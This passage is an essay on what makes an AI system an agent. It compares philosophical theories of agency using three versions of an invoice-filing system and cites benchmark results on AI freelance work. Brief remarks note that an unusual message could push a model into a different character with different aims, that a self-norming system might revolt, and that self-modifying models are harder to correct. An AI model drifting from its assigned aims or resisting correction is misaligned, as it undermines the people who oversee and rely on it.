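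Unlike Foster's, their definition doesn't require memory that outlasts a session, so version C would keep its functional agency if the company wiped its notes every night. More importantly, the two accounts agree that an agent doesn't have to produce its own ends. Miehling and colleagues describe functional agency as autonomy about means, and Foster counts a system as an agent when it pursues objectives that a user specified.

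### Agency as a profile

If agency has several parts and each comes in degrees, one might stop looking for a line between agents and everything else. Joyce Chai and Peter Railton, a computer scientist and a philosopher at the University of Michigan, take this approach in their working paper *Agency in Humans and AI* (2025, updated July 2026). They describe seven capacities that a system can have to different extents, which together make up its "agential profile".

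A motion-sensitive light switch has almost no profile as an agent, since it can only start one fixed response to a stimulus. A sponge larva has a low one. It has only the beginnings of a nervous system and can't plan, but it swims towards light, avoids immediate threats and finds a place on a reef to settle. Chai and Railton compare the larva to a robot vacuum cleaner that learns a map of the room and turns itself on when the floor is dusty. They see little reason to deny that either is an agent, as long as we keep its limits in mind. A speck of dust's movement isn't organised around a task, even if the speck follows the same path as the vacuum cleaner.

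The table applies the seven capacities to the three invoice systems. The ratings are rough, because Chai and Railton set no thresholds.

| Capacity | Version A (script) | Version B (script with one model call) | Version C (always-on agent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Representation: detecting and representing its surroundings, its own state and its options | Low: reads the sender, subject line and printed date | Moderate: also recognises the kind of message | High: takes in the message, the order, its notes and its tools |
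| Goal-directedness: having goals and using its resources to reach them | None: follows its steps even when they don't serve the goal | None: same as A once the label is set | Moderate: pursues the company's goal by steps it selects |
| Expectation: assigning expected values to possible behaviours | None | None | Unclear: can compare options in writing, which may not show how the model selects one |
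| Decision-making: selecting and starting a behaviour by some criterion | Low: one rule sorts messages two ways | Low: picks a label from a short list | High: picks among tools or leaves the matter to a clerk |
| Planning and self-monitoring: carrying out sequences of actions over time | None | None | Moderate: sets a timer to check on its own query |
| Learning: revising expectations when results differ from them | None | None | Moderate: notes change later runs, but the model stays the same |
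| Autonomy: exercising the other six without outside control | Low: runs unattended but has little to exercise | Low: same as A | Moderate: works unattended within its permissions |

Version B scores higher than version A in only one row. If the company replaced version B's model with the most capable one on the market, the labels would become more accurate, but version B still could not plan or learn. A powerful model therefore adds little agency if the surrounding code leaves it nothing to decide.

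Chai and Railton also explain why these capacities belong together. An agent acts on an expectation, so every action tests whether that expectation is right. Version C's email to the packaging firm was a step towards filing the invoice and also a way to find out whether the date was a mistake. They say that, for now, people set most of the final goals of AI systems, which are free to form only sub-goals and plans. They don't think this rules out agency, although humans and other animals can also change their final goals. For example, a passenger chooses a driverless taxi's destination, but the taxi has to choose the turns itself to be useful.

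A scale that begins with light switches has an obvious cost, because almost anything gets some agency. Dung (2025), in *Understanding Artificial Agency*, keeps the idea of a profile but sets a minimum. The philosopher Leonard Dung uses five dimensions:

- goal-directedness, or seeking certain states in many situations and keeping to them when something interferes
- autonomy, or starting to act without someone else's prompt, and at higher levels relying on what one has learned
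- efficacy, or affecting the world without another person stepping in
- planning, or doing something now because it will be useful later
- intentionality, or acting for reasons, which for Dung involves having beliefs and may involve reflecting on them

A system with no goal-directedness is not an agent, because the other four dimensions describe ways of pursuing goals. Dung follows Dennett in testing whether a system has goals in this minimal sense by asking whether attributing them helps us predict, understand or control its behaviour. A pocket calculator fails this test because it has no state that it keeps seeking out.

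Version A probably fails too. If someone renames the packaging firm's folder, the script stops or puts the file in the wrong place, and it doesn't try another way to file the invoice. Version C passes. The Kubernetes operator presumably does too, because its job is to restore a state that something has disturbed. Dung would then count it as a minimal agent, whereas Foster says it isn't one. They disagree because Dung's minimum concerns whether a system keeps to a goal, while Foster's concerns how it arrives at the means.

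Dung also proposes a rule that one system has more agency than another if it scores at least as high on every dimension and higher on at least one. By this rule, version C has more agency than version B. The rule doesn't determine whether version C has more agency overall than the robot vacuum cleaner, because each scores higher than the other on at least one dimension. Version C is far better at planning, but the vacuum cleaner acts directly on the physical world, which Dung requires for high efficacy.

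Other graded accounts divide the subject differently. Wissuchek and Zschech (2025), in *Exploring Agentic Artificial Intelligence Systems*, use eight dimensions, each with ordered levels that start at "non-agentic", and deliberately avoid requiring mental states. All these accounts judge a system by what it can do and mostly set aside whether it has a mind.

### How often the generated work succeeds

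In 2025, the courses of action that AI systems generated rarely worked for long pieces of professional work, which limited the practical importance of all these accounts. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tested AI agents on 240 freelance projects, including architecture, product design, video, game development and data analysis. Most came from professionals on Upwork who had already done the work. The median project had taken a person 11.5 hours and cost $200, and some had taken more than 100 hours.

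Each agent received the brief and the input files and had to work out for itself how to do the project. Three human evaluators then compared each result with the professional's version and decided by majority whether a reasonable client would accept it as the commissioned work. The automation rate is the share of projects on which the AI did at least as well as the professional. "Automation" here means that software does a person's job, whether or not anyone fixed the steps in advance.

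In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, had an automation rate of 2.5%, or one project in forty. The evaluators found poor quality in 46% of the agents' work, missing parts in 36% and corrupted files in about 18%. One typical failure was an eight-second video for a client who had asked for eight minutes. The few successes were mostly in audio, images, writing and simple data visualisation.

The Decoder reported that Claude Fable 5 had reached 16.1% by the middle of 2026. In November, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reported a score of 41.3% for that model at its high-effort setting. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 21.3% and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 20.8%. The best result had risen from one project in forty to about two in five in about thirteen months.

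Better models explain only part of the rise. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* notes that the newer models tested in mid-2026 also had stronger software around them. A Chinese news report, 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), describes one addition, a second agent that plays a demanding client. This agent opens the files, checks them against the brief and sends the work back for correction until it passes or the money runs out. Fable 5 could also spend up to $150 on each project, while the other models had $50. The scores therefore measure a model together with its surrounding software and budget.

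The index also leaves out projects that require talking to the client or working in a team. Version C's job depends on writing to a supplier and waiting three days for an answer, so a high score on the index doesn't show that a system would do that job well.

Even a perfect score would not settle whether these systems have agency, because the evaluators judged the finished work and not how the system produced it. A fixed program that produced the same logo would have scored just as well. Failure doesn't show a lack of agency either, since a beginner who loses every game of chess is still trying to win. The agent that delivered eight seconds of video had also put together its own course of action.

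Competence has some bearing on the question if we accept Dung's test. If an agent fails 39 times out of 40, knowing its goal doesn't help much in predicting what it will deliver. As the success rate rises, the goal becomes a better guide to the result, even when we can't guess the steps. The rise from 2.5% to 41.3% therefore makes it more useful to describe these systems in terms of goals, and harder to dismiss their plans as text that only looks like planning.

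Philosophers who require more for agency can accept all of this. In *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency*, Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025) grant that current AI systems are "highly sophisticated" but deny that they have genuine agency. One of their reasons is that such systems work within rigid, pre-programmed objectives, which they contrast with true goal-directed behaviour. Even if version C handled every invoice perfectly, it would still be pursuing the company's objective, so a higher success rate would not resolve their objection.

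## The view that agency requires beliefs, desires and intentions

Unlike Foster or Miehling and colleagues, philosophers of action usually begin with the agent's mind. The standard conception, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* calls it, is that a being has agency if it can act intentionally, which usually means acting for a reason. If someone turns on a light and unintentionally alerts a burglar, alerting the burglar still counts as something the person did, because it came from an intentional act. If a falling book had hit the switch instead, the burglar would still have been alerted, but nobody would have acted.

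For version C, then, it matters whether it wrote to the packaging firm for a reason, and what having a reason involves.

### Davidson on reasons and causes

Donald Davidson gave the best-known answer in 1963. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009), he took a reason for acting to consist of a favourable attitude towards actions of some kind and a belief that this action is of that kind. On this view, Version C would need something like a desire to get the invoice date settled and a belief that writing to the supplier would help.

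The desire and belief must also cause the action. People often have several reasons for doing something and act on only one of them. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Herbert Davidson*, Davidson thought that only causation could explain the difference between having a reason and acting on it. Suppose the clerk who used to run the inbox wanted the date settled and also wanted to embarrass a careless supplier. Either desire would be a reason to send the query, but perhaps only one of them led the clerk to send it. Similarly, a language model's justification for an email it has just sent may be excellent and still have nothing to do with what produced the email.

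A person's desire and belief can cause a movement without making it intentional. Davidson imagined a climber who wants to be rid of the weight and danger of holding another man on a rope, and believes that letting go would achieve this. This desire and belief so unnerve him that his grip loosens, but he doesn't drop the man intentionally. Philosophers call this a deviant causal chain, and still disagree about how to rule such chains out.

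Version C could also have a deviant causal chain. Suppose its notes about unsettled dates overflowed the context window, and the harness responded to the error by sending every supplier a standard request to confirm recent dates. A stored goal would have caused the packaging firm to receive the right question, but version C would not have acted on that goal. In the Monday run, by contrast, the model received both dates and wrote an email about the mismatch between them. That is some evidence that the content of the goal guided the action, as Davidson's account requires.

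### Bratman on intentions as commitments

Davidson at first explained intentions entirely in terms of desires and beliefs, but later accepted that this account left out intentions for the future. A person can intend to write a book review without having opened the book. The philosopher Michael Bratman built a theory around such cases.

Bratman (1984) argues in *Two Faces of Intention* that intentions are distinct states of mind because they have to fit together in a way that desires do not. Someone can rationally want to play basketball today and want to finish a paper today while knowing there is time for only one, but it would be irrational for them to intend to do both.

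Bratman's later paper, *Planning and the Stability of Intention* (1992), gives two reasons for settling things in advance. Deliberation takes time, so it helps to do some of it beforehand, and people have to coordinate with others and with their own later activities. In his example, he intends to fly home to San Francisco on Sunday evening, so he has to work out how to get to the airport. His other plans rule out some options, such as an afternoon limousine that would clash with meeting a friend. If he settles on a cab at six, at six he will normally at least try to take one. He also won't keep reopening the question of whether to go.

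An alarm does much less than this. Suppose that on Tuesday a clerk asks version C to clear the backlog of unfiled invoices. If Monday's decision to wait for the supplier was a commitment, Tuesday's run should leave the packaging firm's invoice alone and file the rest. But the timer is only an entry in a database, so unless the harness also loads a note about the open query, the model may file the invoice under the wrong date. The timer will still go off on Thursday, but it will not have affected any decision before then.

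The commitment should also lead version C to look for ways to carry it out. If it receives an automatic reply saying that the firm's office is closed until Friday, it should move the timer or find another contact. On Thursday, it should check for an answer without reconsidering whether the date matters.

Bratman doesn't think people should stick to their plans whatever happens. Someone who has chosen the theatre over a piano concert may find that the theatre tickets cost more than expected. Thinking again could lead to a better choice, but it takes time and may upset other arrangements. Roughly, it is worth reconsidering when

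V(new) − V(old) > c

where V(old) is the value of keeping to the plan, V(new) is the value of the option that the person would choose instead, and c is the cost of reconsidering. People can't work this out every time, since doing so would use up the time they hoped to save, so they mostly rely on habit. For version C, c includes the price of the extra model calls and the risk of sending the supplier a second query that contradicts the first.

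A programmer could build some of this stability into the harness, for example by locking an invoice while a query about it is open. Bratman would have little reason to object that this is only code, since *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning* (Bratman, Israel and Pollack, 1988) outlines an architecture for an artificial agent whose plans limit its further reasoning. But the same lock in version A would not be an intention, because version A does no deliberation that the lock could limit.

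### The argument from stored plans and memories

*AI Wellbeing* (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini 2025) argues that some existing AI systems probably have beliefs and desires. Its larger aim is to show that things can go well or badly for such systems, but the argument for beliefs and desires doesn't depend on that conclusion.

They rely mainly on the "language agents" that Park and colleagues built in 2023 for a simulated town called Smallville. Each agent begins with a written backstory that gives its occupation, relationships and goals. The program adds the agent's observations to a "memory stream", a growing file of English sentences. The language model, GPT-3.5, scores these memories for importance and picks out the relevant ones. It then draws general conclusions from them, such as what the agent values, and writes a plan for the day, which it can revise in response to events. The conclusions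 and plans go into the memory stream too.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini first identify candidates for an agent's beliefs and desires. On their account, an agent believes something if its memory stream contains a sentence stating it, and desires something if the stream contains a sentence to the effect that the agent desires it. They then test these candidates against the main philosophical theories.

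Dispositional theories define belief and desire by how someone tends to act. On Robert Stalnaker's version, a person desires something if they tend to act in ways that would achieve it if their beliefs were true. One Smallville agent's backstory included the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. The agent visited every resident, invited them, asked what activities they would like and used their answers in its plans, so it seems to have had the right dispositions for desiring the party. Interpretationist theories attribute beliefs and desires when they make sense of what someone does, and it is hard to make sense of all those conversations without attributing that desire to the agent.

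Representational theories require more. Jerry Fodor's version requires internal states that can be true or false, or satisfied or unsatisfied, that have causal powers, and that largely obey the generalisations of everyday psychology. The sentences in the memory stream have meaning and affect what the agent does, and people can use them to explain its behaviour. Fodor thought humans think in an inner language, and Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini observe that for these agents the language is English.

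Some theories imply that language agents may lack beliefs or desires. If desiring something means being disposed to feel pleasure at it, a system without conscious experience has no desires. Eric Schwitzgebel includes conscious experience among the dispositions that make up belief, so an unconscious system could be at most a borderline believer. Theories that define mental states by the detailed findings of human psychology may also exclude language agents. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini regard these as minority views or give reasons to doubt them, and they conclude only that a wide range of theories allows language agents to have beliefs and desires.

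The argument applies fairly well to version C. Version C's note about misdated invoices would be a belief, and its standing instruction to get invoices filed would be a desire. But Davidson's account also requires a belief that writing to the supplier would help, and no note contains it. That information came from the model's training, so we have to ask whether the model itself represents anything.

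In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2024) argue that language models meet key conditions of several leading theories of representation, and treat a model's dispositions to act as a separate question. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* reviews a relevant experiment on a model trained only to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. The model developed an internal representation of the board, and when researchers altered this representation, the model's moves changed. This is evidence that the model used the representation, since a model can contain information that it never uses.

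Friedman and Duede (2026) consider methods that examine a model's internals too fragile to establish beliefs, desires or intentions unless researchers ground those methods in behaviour (*Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*). Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) combine behavioural and internal evidence in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*.

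### The intentional stance

Dennett's approach makes it less important to find particular sentences or circuits. Taking the intentional stance towards something means predicting its behaviour by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. A chess player facing a computer does better to assume that it wants to protect its queen than to trace the current through its chips. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* treats this as a purely practical strategy. Dennett went further and held that anything whose behaviour the strategy predicts well is a believer in the fullest sense.

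The philosopher Christian List thinks that defining agency by the success of the intentional stance makes it depend too much on the interpreter. In *Can AI systems have free will?*, List (2025) treats that success as evidence of agency instead. Similarly, physicists believe in gravity because it explains so much, but they don't think gravity exists because they use it in explanations.

List uses this method to set three conditions for free will. The system must be an intentional agent, it must have alternative possibilities, and its intentional states must control what it does. Control requires that the system would not have acted without the relevant state, and that with that state it would also have acted in other similar circumstances. So if version C controlled its email to the supplier, it would not have written if it had represented the date as correct, and it would have written about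 a similar mismatch on another firm's invoice.

The condition about alternatives seems to exclude any computer whose program fully determines its next step. List replies that what is possible depends on the level of description. Let s be the complete low-level state of version C, including every number in the computation, and let m(s) be a coarser description in terms of its goal, information and options. If the system is deterministic, s allows only one action, f(s). But two low-level states can fit the same coarser description and lead to different actions:

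m(s₁) = m(s₂), while f(s₁) ≠ f(s₂)

Relative to m, version C could therefore either write to the supplier or pass the invoice to a clerk. A tossed coin could also land either way relative to an ordinary description of the toss. Such alternatives matter only if the system is already an intentional agent, so most of the argument depends on List's first condition. List sets out criteria but does not try to settle whether any current system meets them.

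*A Taxonomy of Agents From The Intentional Stance* (Hallgren, 2026) takes Dennett's idea in the other direction and treats calling something an agent as a choice of model, which people make because it compresses a lot of behaviour into a short description. A slime mould, for example, has no brain but can find the shortest route through a maze to food. A control theorist can model it with feedback equations that need no memory beyond its current state. A developmental biologist may treat each region of the mould as pursuing a local goal, while a cognitive scientist may deny that it is an agent at all. Hallgren thinks each model predicts some things better than the others. The feedback equations work well in stable conditions, for instance, while the biologist's model works better when there are new disturbances.

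Hallgren also compares what six fields include in their models of agents. All six need goal-directedness. Robotics and cognitive science also need memory, but control engineering needs almost none. This may explain some of the disagreement over whether an agent needs lasting memory, since the people who disagree are often trying to predict different things.

One standard way to make the idea of compression exact, from work by Jorma Rissanen that Hallgren cites, is to choose the model M that minimises

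L(M) + L(D | M)

where L(M) is the length of the model and L(D | M) is the length of whatever must be added to recover the observed behaviour D. Version A's script is short and leaves almost nothing to add, so attributing desires to it only makes the description longer. For version C, "it is trying to get the date confirmed" is a very short model that accounts for the email, the note and the timer. An engineer who wants to know why a note failed to load needs a different model, one that describes the harness. Hallgren can accept both models, whereas List would add that the success of the first is evidence of something real in version C.

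### Butlin on learning from results

Pacherie points out that starting from human intentional action makes simpler forms of agency difficult to explain. In *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* (2022), the philosopher Patrick Butlin starts instead with the most basic difference between agents and everything else, which he finds in how a system learned to do what it does.

In supervised learning, a system trains on examples paired with correct answers. In reinforcement learning, it takes actions and receives rewards, and training makes the rewarded behaviour more likely. Both methods produce systems that respond selectively to their inputs, which is enough for agency on the criteria Butlin takes from the philosopher Fred Dretske. Butlin thinks these criteria are too permissive. A spam filter learns to give a better answer to each message, regardless of what happens afterwards. A reinforcement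 learner can learn to make a move that is worthless in itself because it leads to a better position later. It exploits how its outputs affect its later inputs, and Butlin argues that this kind of learning gives a system goals.

Butlin's minimal agent doesn't need a belief it could state or a plan for next week. The model call in version B works like the spam filter, since nothing it receives later depends on the label it gives. Version C's email is useful only because of the reply it may bring. But this pattern isn't enough for agency, because the goal also has to come from learning. Developers usually train language models to predict text and then use reinforcement learning, sometimes on long tasks with tools. On Butlin's account, the reinforcement learning would be the best reason to think version C has goals, though these may be general, such as completing whatever task it receives.

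Version C can also learn from results through its notes. If the packaging firm replies that it always invoices before the order goes through, version C can correct its note and stop querying those dates. Butlin's argument is about training, so extending it to notes would require further argument.

### Inconsistent answers

A person who believes the deadline is Thursday will normally say so however someone phrases the question. Language models' answers sometimes change with the wording, which suggests that there may be no stable belief behind them. In *Position*, Perrier and Bennett (2025) argue that language-model agents inherit such problems from their models even when they have external memory and tools, and that people should not treat them as normal agents.

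List uses an argument from Levinstein and Herrmann to answer the claim that a text predictor could not have beliefs at all. Training rewards a model for predicting text, but an accurate internal picture of the world may help it do so, just as investing or planning a journey gives people a reason to form accurate beliefs. Whether a given model has formed such a picture is then largely an empirical question, and the argument doesn't show that any particular model has stable beliefs.

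Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini accept part of the objection, since they doubt that a language model on its own has stable enough desires to count as an agent. Their argument depends on the files around the model. Version C's standing instruction stays the same from one run to the next, but the model may not interpret it consistently. Researchers can test this by repeating runs.

### Continuing a text about an agent

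The model may instead only be writing about an assistant that wants invoices filed, much as a novelist writes about a detective. For this reason, Murray Shanahan and colleagues recommend describing what chatbots say as role-play. In *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) make the stronger claim that a model's words would have literal meanings only if the model had certain kinds of intentions, which it cannot plausibly have. If they are right, the sentences in version C's notes are poor candidates for beliefs.

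Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini consider a novelist who works out what each character would do from the character's beliefs and desires. To avoid concluding that the characters have minds, they suggest the further condition that something has beliefs and desires of its own only if we can explain its behaviour without appealing to someone else's thoughts about that behaviour. They illustrate this with a marionette. Each of its movements, however lifelike, happens because of the puppeteer's thoughts about that movement.

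This condition separates version C of the invoice system from versions A and B. A programmer thought about each step that version A takes and each branch in version B, but nobody at the company had thought about querying the packaging firm's date. The only possible puppeteer for version C's email is the language model. It can be a puppeteer only if it has thoughts about what the assistant should do, and in that case part of version C has a mind.

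Version C's text includes tool calls with real effects, and the results come back as new input. The model is therefore doing real work even if, as a sceptic can still say, its own aim (if it has one) is to continue the text convincingly and it doesn't care about invoices. In the same way, an actor playing a waiter is also waiting tables if he takes real orders and brings real soup. The comparison with acting raises a more serious doubt about whether the model's aims are stable, because an unusual message might lead it to play a different character with different aims.

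### Thermostats

If being predictable from beliefs and desires is enough for agency, then a thermostat, which Franklin and Graesser accepted as an agent, seems to qualify. It can be described as "wanting" the room at 20 degrees and "believing" that it is too cold. Dennett usually replies that the intentional stance must predict behaviour better than treating the thing as a physical object or an artefact, and List similarly requires it to be clearly superior to the alternatives. Anyone who understands a thermostat's switch can predict its behaviour well without mentioning beliefs.

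List's treatment of chess computers is less convincing. He says we can describe a chess computer without mentioning choice, as a rule that takes each position to the next. But the rule is that the computer makes whichever move scores highest on its objective function, and List admits in a footnote that this may not have removed the goal. There is also a risk that agency will depend on how much we know. If researchers found a short mechanical explanation of version C, List would have less reason to call it an agent, although nothing about version C would have changed. List can accept this because he treats the explanation only as evidence of agency, but it is harder for Dennett to accept because he defines agency by predictive success.

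### The three invoice systems

The table applies each account to the invoice systems, which the philosophers themselves don't discuss.

| Account | Version A (script) | Version B (script with one model call) | Version C (always-on agent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson | Not an agent: has no beliefs or desires | Not an agent: no desire leads to its steps | An agent if its goal and information cause its actions through their content |
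| Bratman | Has no intentions: does no deliberating | Has no intentions: makes no plans | Has intentions if an open query limits what later runs consider |
| Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini | No beliefs or desires: a programmer thought of every step | Not a language agent: a programmer thought of every branch | Has beliefs and desires on most theories |
| Dennett and List | Not an agent: the script explains it better | Probably not an agent: the code explains all but the label | Probably an agent: its goal explains steps that nobody wrote |
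| Hallgren | Best modelled by its script | Best modelled by its script and a classifier | Best modelled as an agent for predicting its next step, and as a mechanism for repairs |
| Butlin | Not an agent: has learned nothing | Not an agent: its output doesn't affect its later input | A minimal agent if its model learned from the results of its actions |

Versions B and C could use the same language model. If that model represents a message as a payment reminder, it may have a belief even in version B, on a representational theory. But version B has no desire that the belief could help satisfy, and its code would carry out the same steps if a coin toss had produced the label.

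## The view that agency must originate inside the system

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini look for an agent's beliefs and desires in text files stored beside the language model. The company that runs version C can read, edit or delete those files, and it wrote the most important one itself. Some researchers think an agent's goals and self-control have to come from within, so a system like version C only borrows its agency from the people and software around it.

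People who hold this view disagree about what "inside" means. Some computer scientists want the capacities for agency to be part of what the system has learned. A group of cognitive scientists starts from living cells and requires an agent to keep itself going through its own actions.

### Agentic and agentive systems

In *Critique of Agent Model*, the computer scientists Xing, Deng and Hou (2026) ask where automation ends and agency begins. They draw on Descartes, who grounded agency in independent thought, and on the autonomous beings of science fiction. They analyse agents along five dimensions (goal, identity, decision-making, self-regulation and learning). They argue that a genuine agent has internalised the structures behind all five, and that it isn't enough for engineers to assemble these structures around a model as "external scaffolding".

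On this view, a system is "agentic" if its competence lies in engineered workflows and "agentive" if its capabilities arise within it. "Workflow" is used more broadly here than by Schluntz and Zhang, and it covers version C, whose memory, timers and limits are all in the harness. Version C is therefore agentic but not agentive.

Xing and colleagues also propose an architecture for an agentive system, the Goal-Identity-Configurator (GIC). The table compares GIC with version C, which they don't discuss.

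| Dimension | Version C | GIC |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | The company's standing instructions, plus sub-goals that the model adds during a run | A hierarchy of goals that the system breaks down for itself |
| Identity | A name, a written role and stored notes | An identity that evolves |
| Decision-making | The model picks a tool call from those the harness allows | The system simulates the results of possible actions |
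| Self-regulation | Timers, spending caps, approval steps and a stopping rule | A learned component, the configurator, regulates the system |
| Learning | New notes, with no change to the model | The system trains itself on real and simulated experience |

Version C does best on decision-making, since the model itself produces each choice of tool. GIC would add a separately trained world model, which predicts how a situation will change after an action. *PAN 2* (2026) describes one such model and lists three requirements for an agent to learn from it: the model must carry the state of the world from one turn to the next, hold information that the agent can get only by acting, and extend the world as the agent explores. To rehearse the query to the packaging firm, for example, GIC would need a simulated supplier that has the correct date but gives it only when asked.

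Version C depends on its files most obviously for its identity. *Time, Identity and Consciousness in Language Model Agents* (2026) translates statements about an agent's identity into conditions on its software. For instance, an agent can count as being named Alice if the word "Alice" appears in its system prompt. By the same method, being the company's invoice assistant amounts to a few sentences in version C's standing instructions, and a clerk could turn it into a travel assistant by editing them. Perrier and Bennett describe an "identity crisis" in language-model agents, and point out that nobody can govern an agent without criteria for what it is and is not.

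The two systems also learn differently, since version C's parameters stay fixed. In a passage quoted by the education writer Stephen Downes (2026), Xing and colleagues call for learning that is "continuous and endogenous". Their agent would update its own parameters after real interactions and also train on imagined ones. If version C worked this way, the packaging firm's reply would change the model itself, and the model would retain the lesson even if all its notes were lost.

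In a comment posted with *Critique of Agent Model*, Deng says that better agents will come from "models that can harness themselves". This makes errors harder for the company to correct, because a clerk can open and fix a false note much more easily than anyone can find and remove a false lesson spread across billions of parameters. Xing and colleagues intend to keep agentive systems under human oversight, and they discuss how people could audit and control them.

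### Three conditions and a bacterium

In an older paper, *Defining Agency*, Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde (2009) explain more fully why agency would have to originate inside the system. They reviewed earlier definitions, including Franklin and Graesser's, and complained that many relied on undefined terms such as "sensing", "action" and "goal". The definitions all described a system doing something by itself, according to certain goals or norms, in an environment. From this they drew three conditions, which they consider necessary and jointly sufficient for agency.

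The individuality condition requires a system to distinguish itself from its surroundings. A table, a pen, a computer and a lamp make up a "workplace" only because someone finds it useful to group them. If every agent needed an observer to mark it off, that observer would be an agent who needed another observer, and so on. Some agents must therefore mark themselves off. This is also an argument against Timaite and Castelle's view that agency is a status people ascribe. However, McGann (2014), in *Situated Agency*, reviews the three conditions and still asks whether "agency" is a purely ascriptive term.

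Interactional asymmetry means that the system is an active source of what passes between it and its environment. Barandiaran and colleagues found this hard to define. It can't just mean supplying the energy, because a gliding bird lets the wind do most of the work. Statistical measures of influence don't work well either, since someone diving off a cliff and someone falling off it go through almost the same motion. Their solution is that an agent can alter the conditions of the interaction. If S is the state of the agent and E the state of the environment, then

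dS/dt = F(S, E; Q)

dE/dt = G(S, E; Q)

Δp = H(S)

where Q is the set of conditions on the interaction and p stands for some of those conditions. The first two equations are symmetrical, because each side affects the other. The third holds only for a limited time and introduces the asymmetry. The diver's muscles change p, replacing solid ground with free fall, and gravity does the rest.

The last condition, normativity, is that the system acts according to its own norms, which it can meet or fail to meet. A planet can't fail to follow the law of gravity, so that law isn't a norm for it. The tremors of a person with Parkinson's disease meet the first two conditions, since a distinct individual is their source, but they aren't actions because they don't follow any norm. When a cat warms her kitten, the result is good by the kitten's own norms, but the cat is the one acting.

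A bacterium swimming towards sugar meets all three conditions. Its metabolism produces the molecules it is made of, including the membrane that separates it from its surroundings. Because this chemistry would break down without supplies, sugar is good for the bacterium and poison is bad for it, whatever an observer may think. The bacterium moves towards the sugar by changing how its flagella rotate. Barandiaran and colleagues therefore define an agent as a self-sustaining organisation that regulates its interactions with its environment in ways that help to sustain it. A thermostat doesn't qualify, because someone else chose its target of 20 degrees and a cold room doesn't harm it.

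### Why language models fall short

In *Transforming Agency*, Barandiaran and Almendros (2024) apply the three conditions to language models and conclude that the models fail two of them, individuality and normativity, and only partly meet the third, asymmetry. They accept that a philosopher who equates thinking with drawing inferences from representations could comfortably call these models agents.

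Defenders of this view who ask whether a language model is an individual find it hard to say what the system is. It could be the text passing through the model, the mathematical operations that transform the text, or the hardware, which runs in the same way whatever it processes. None of these produces or repairs itself, and using a language model does not change it.

On normativity, Barandiaran and Almendros argue that nothing is at stake for the model. Engineers set the measure of error that guides its training, and the model doesn't deteriorate if it answers badly. They describe its output as "purpose-structured" because it learned from text that people wrote for a purpose, but they think it doesn't care whether it achieves anything. If version C files an invoice under the wrong month, the mistake causes a problem for the company but doesn't affect version C's run on Thursday.

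One of their supporting points is out of date. They say a model never realises it has made a mistake unless someone prompts it to look, but they also note that newer "reasoning" models have self-evaluation built in. Their main point still holds, because a model can check its own work without having any stake in the result.

They are more willing to grant asymmetry. A bare model only reacts to prompts, but the text it produces becomes part of its next input, and memory and tools strengthen this effect. They compare the model to something rolling downhill that can partly reshape the slope. Version C changes what it will later receive when it writes to the supplier and sets a timer.

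Barandiaran and Almendros suggest that the lack of agency may be an intended safety feature. A system that could create its own norms might accept other people's commands, but it could also revolt.

### A history of its own

Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil (2024) argue in *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models* that keeping memory outside the model need not rule out agency. They define agents as systems that "things can be up to". For example, it can be up to a cat whether it pushes a glass off the table, but not whether it sheds hair.

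On their account, what is up to an agent depends on three factors: its accessible history (what it has learned and achieved as an individual), its adaptive repertoire (the ways it can interact with the world, which it can extend), and its environment. The agent's actions and goals change these factors, which then affect what it does next. Its first goals can come from a programmer or from nature, as long as it goes on to develop others. For example, a capuchin monkey looking for food learns from its peers to crack things open with a stone, and may then set about opening objects it has never seen another monkey try.

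Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil conclude that the language models of 2024 were not agents, but that engineers already had the necessary parts. The Smallville characters had individual histories and made new plans, though only in a simulated town. Coscientist, a system built on GPT-4, planned and ran real chemistry experiments, but it had four fixed modules and returned to its starting state after each experiment. A system with Smallville's kind of memory and Coscientist's access to the world could be an artificial agent if it could also adapt its modules.

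Version C comes close to this description. It deals with real suppliers, and its notes give it a history that another copy of the same model would lack. That history also led to a new goal, to check the packaging firm's dates. Its repertoire is more doubtful, because the company chose its tools. It can still find new uses for them, and it could extend them if the company let it write and keep its own scripts.

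Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil require an agent's behaviour to reflect what it has learned as an individual. They deny that single-celled organisms meet this requirement, because such an organism's reaction to light seems to depend on its species rather than its experience. On this account, the bacterium that Barandiaran and colleagues use as their model case is not an agent, but something like version C might be. Behaviour can evidently come from within a system in different ways, through its individual history or through keeping itself alive.

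### Where the system ends

Xing and colleagues' objection to version C relies on a boundary between the system and its scaffolding, but engineers often draw that boundary elsewhere. *Harness Engineering* (2026) defines an agent as a model plus a harness, and *When Agents Fail* (2026) treats each pairing of the two as a distinct agent, with the environment outside it. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) counts prompts, memory, tools and scheduling logic as part of the agent's configuration. On these definitions, version C's notes and timers are inside the system. The definitions exist to help engineers compare and improve software, so they don't show that the model and harness together have agency, only that something outside the model can still be part of the agent.

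The boundary also moves. Claude Opus 4.5 no longer needed the context resets that Anthropic had built for Claude Sonnet 4.5, so a form of self-regulation had moved from the harness into the model. *Dalek* (2026) describes a harness from DeepSeek in which every component, including the loop, is a plug-in, and the model can define new packages while it runs. These packages disappear on restart unless someone saves them through the configuration. It is hard to say whether such a package is scaffolding or something the system made for itself.

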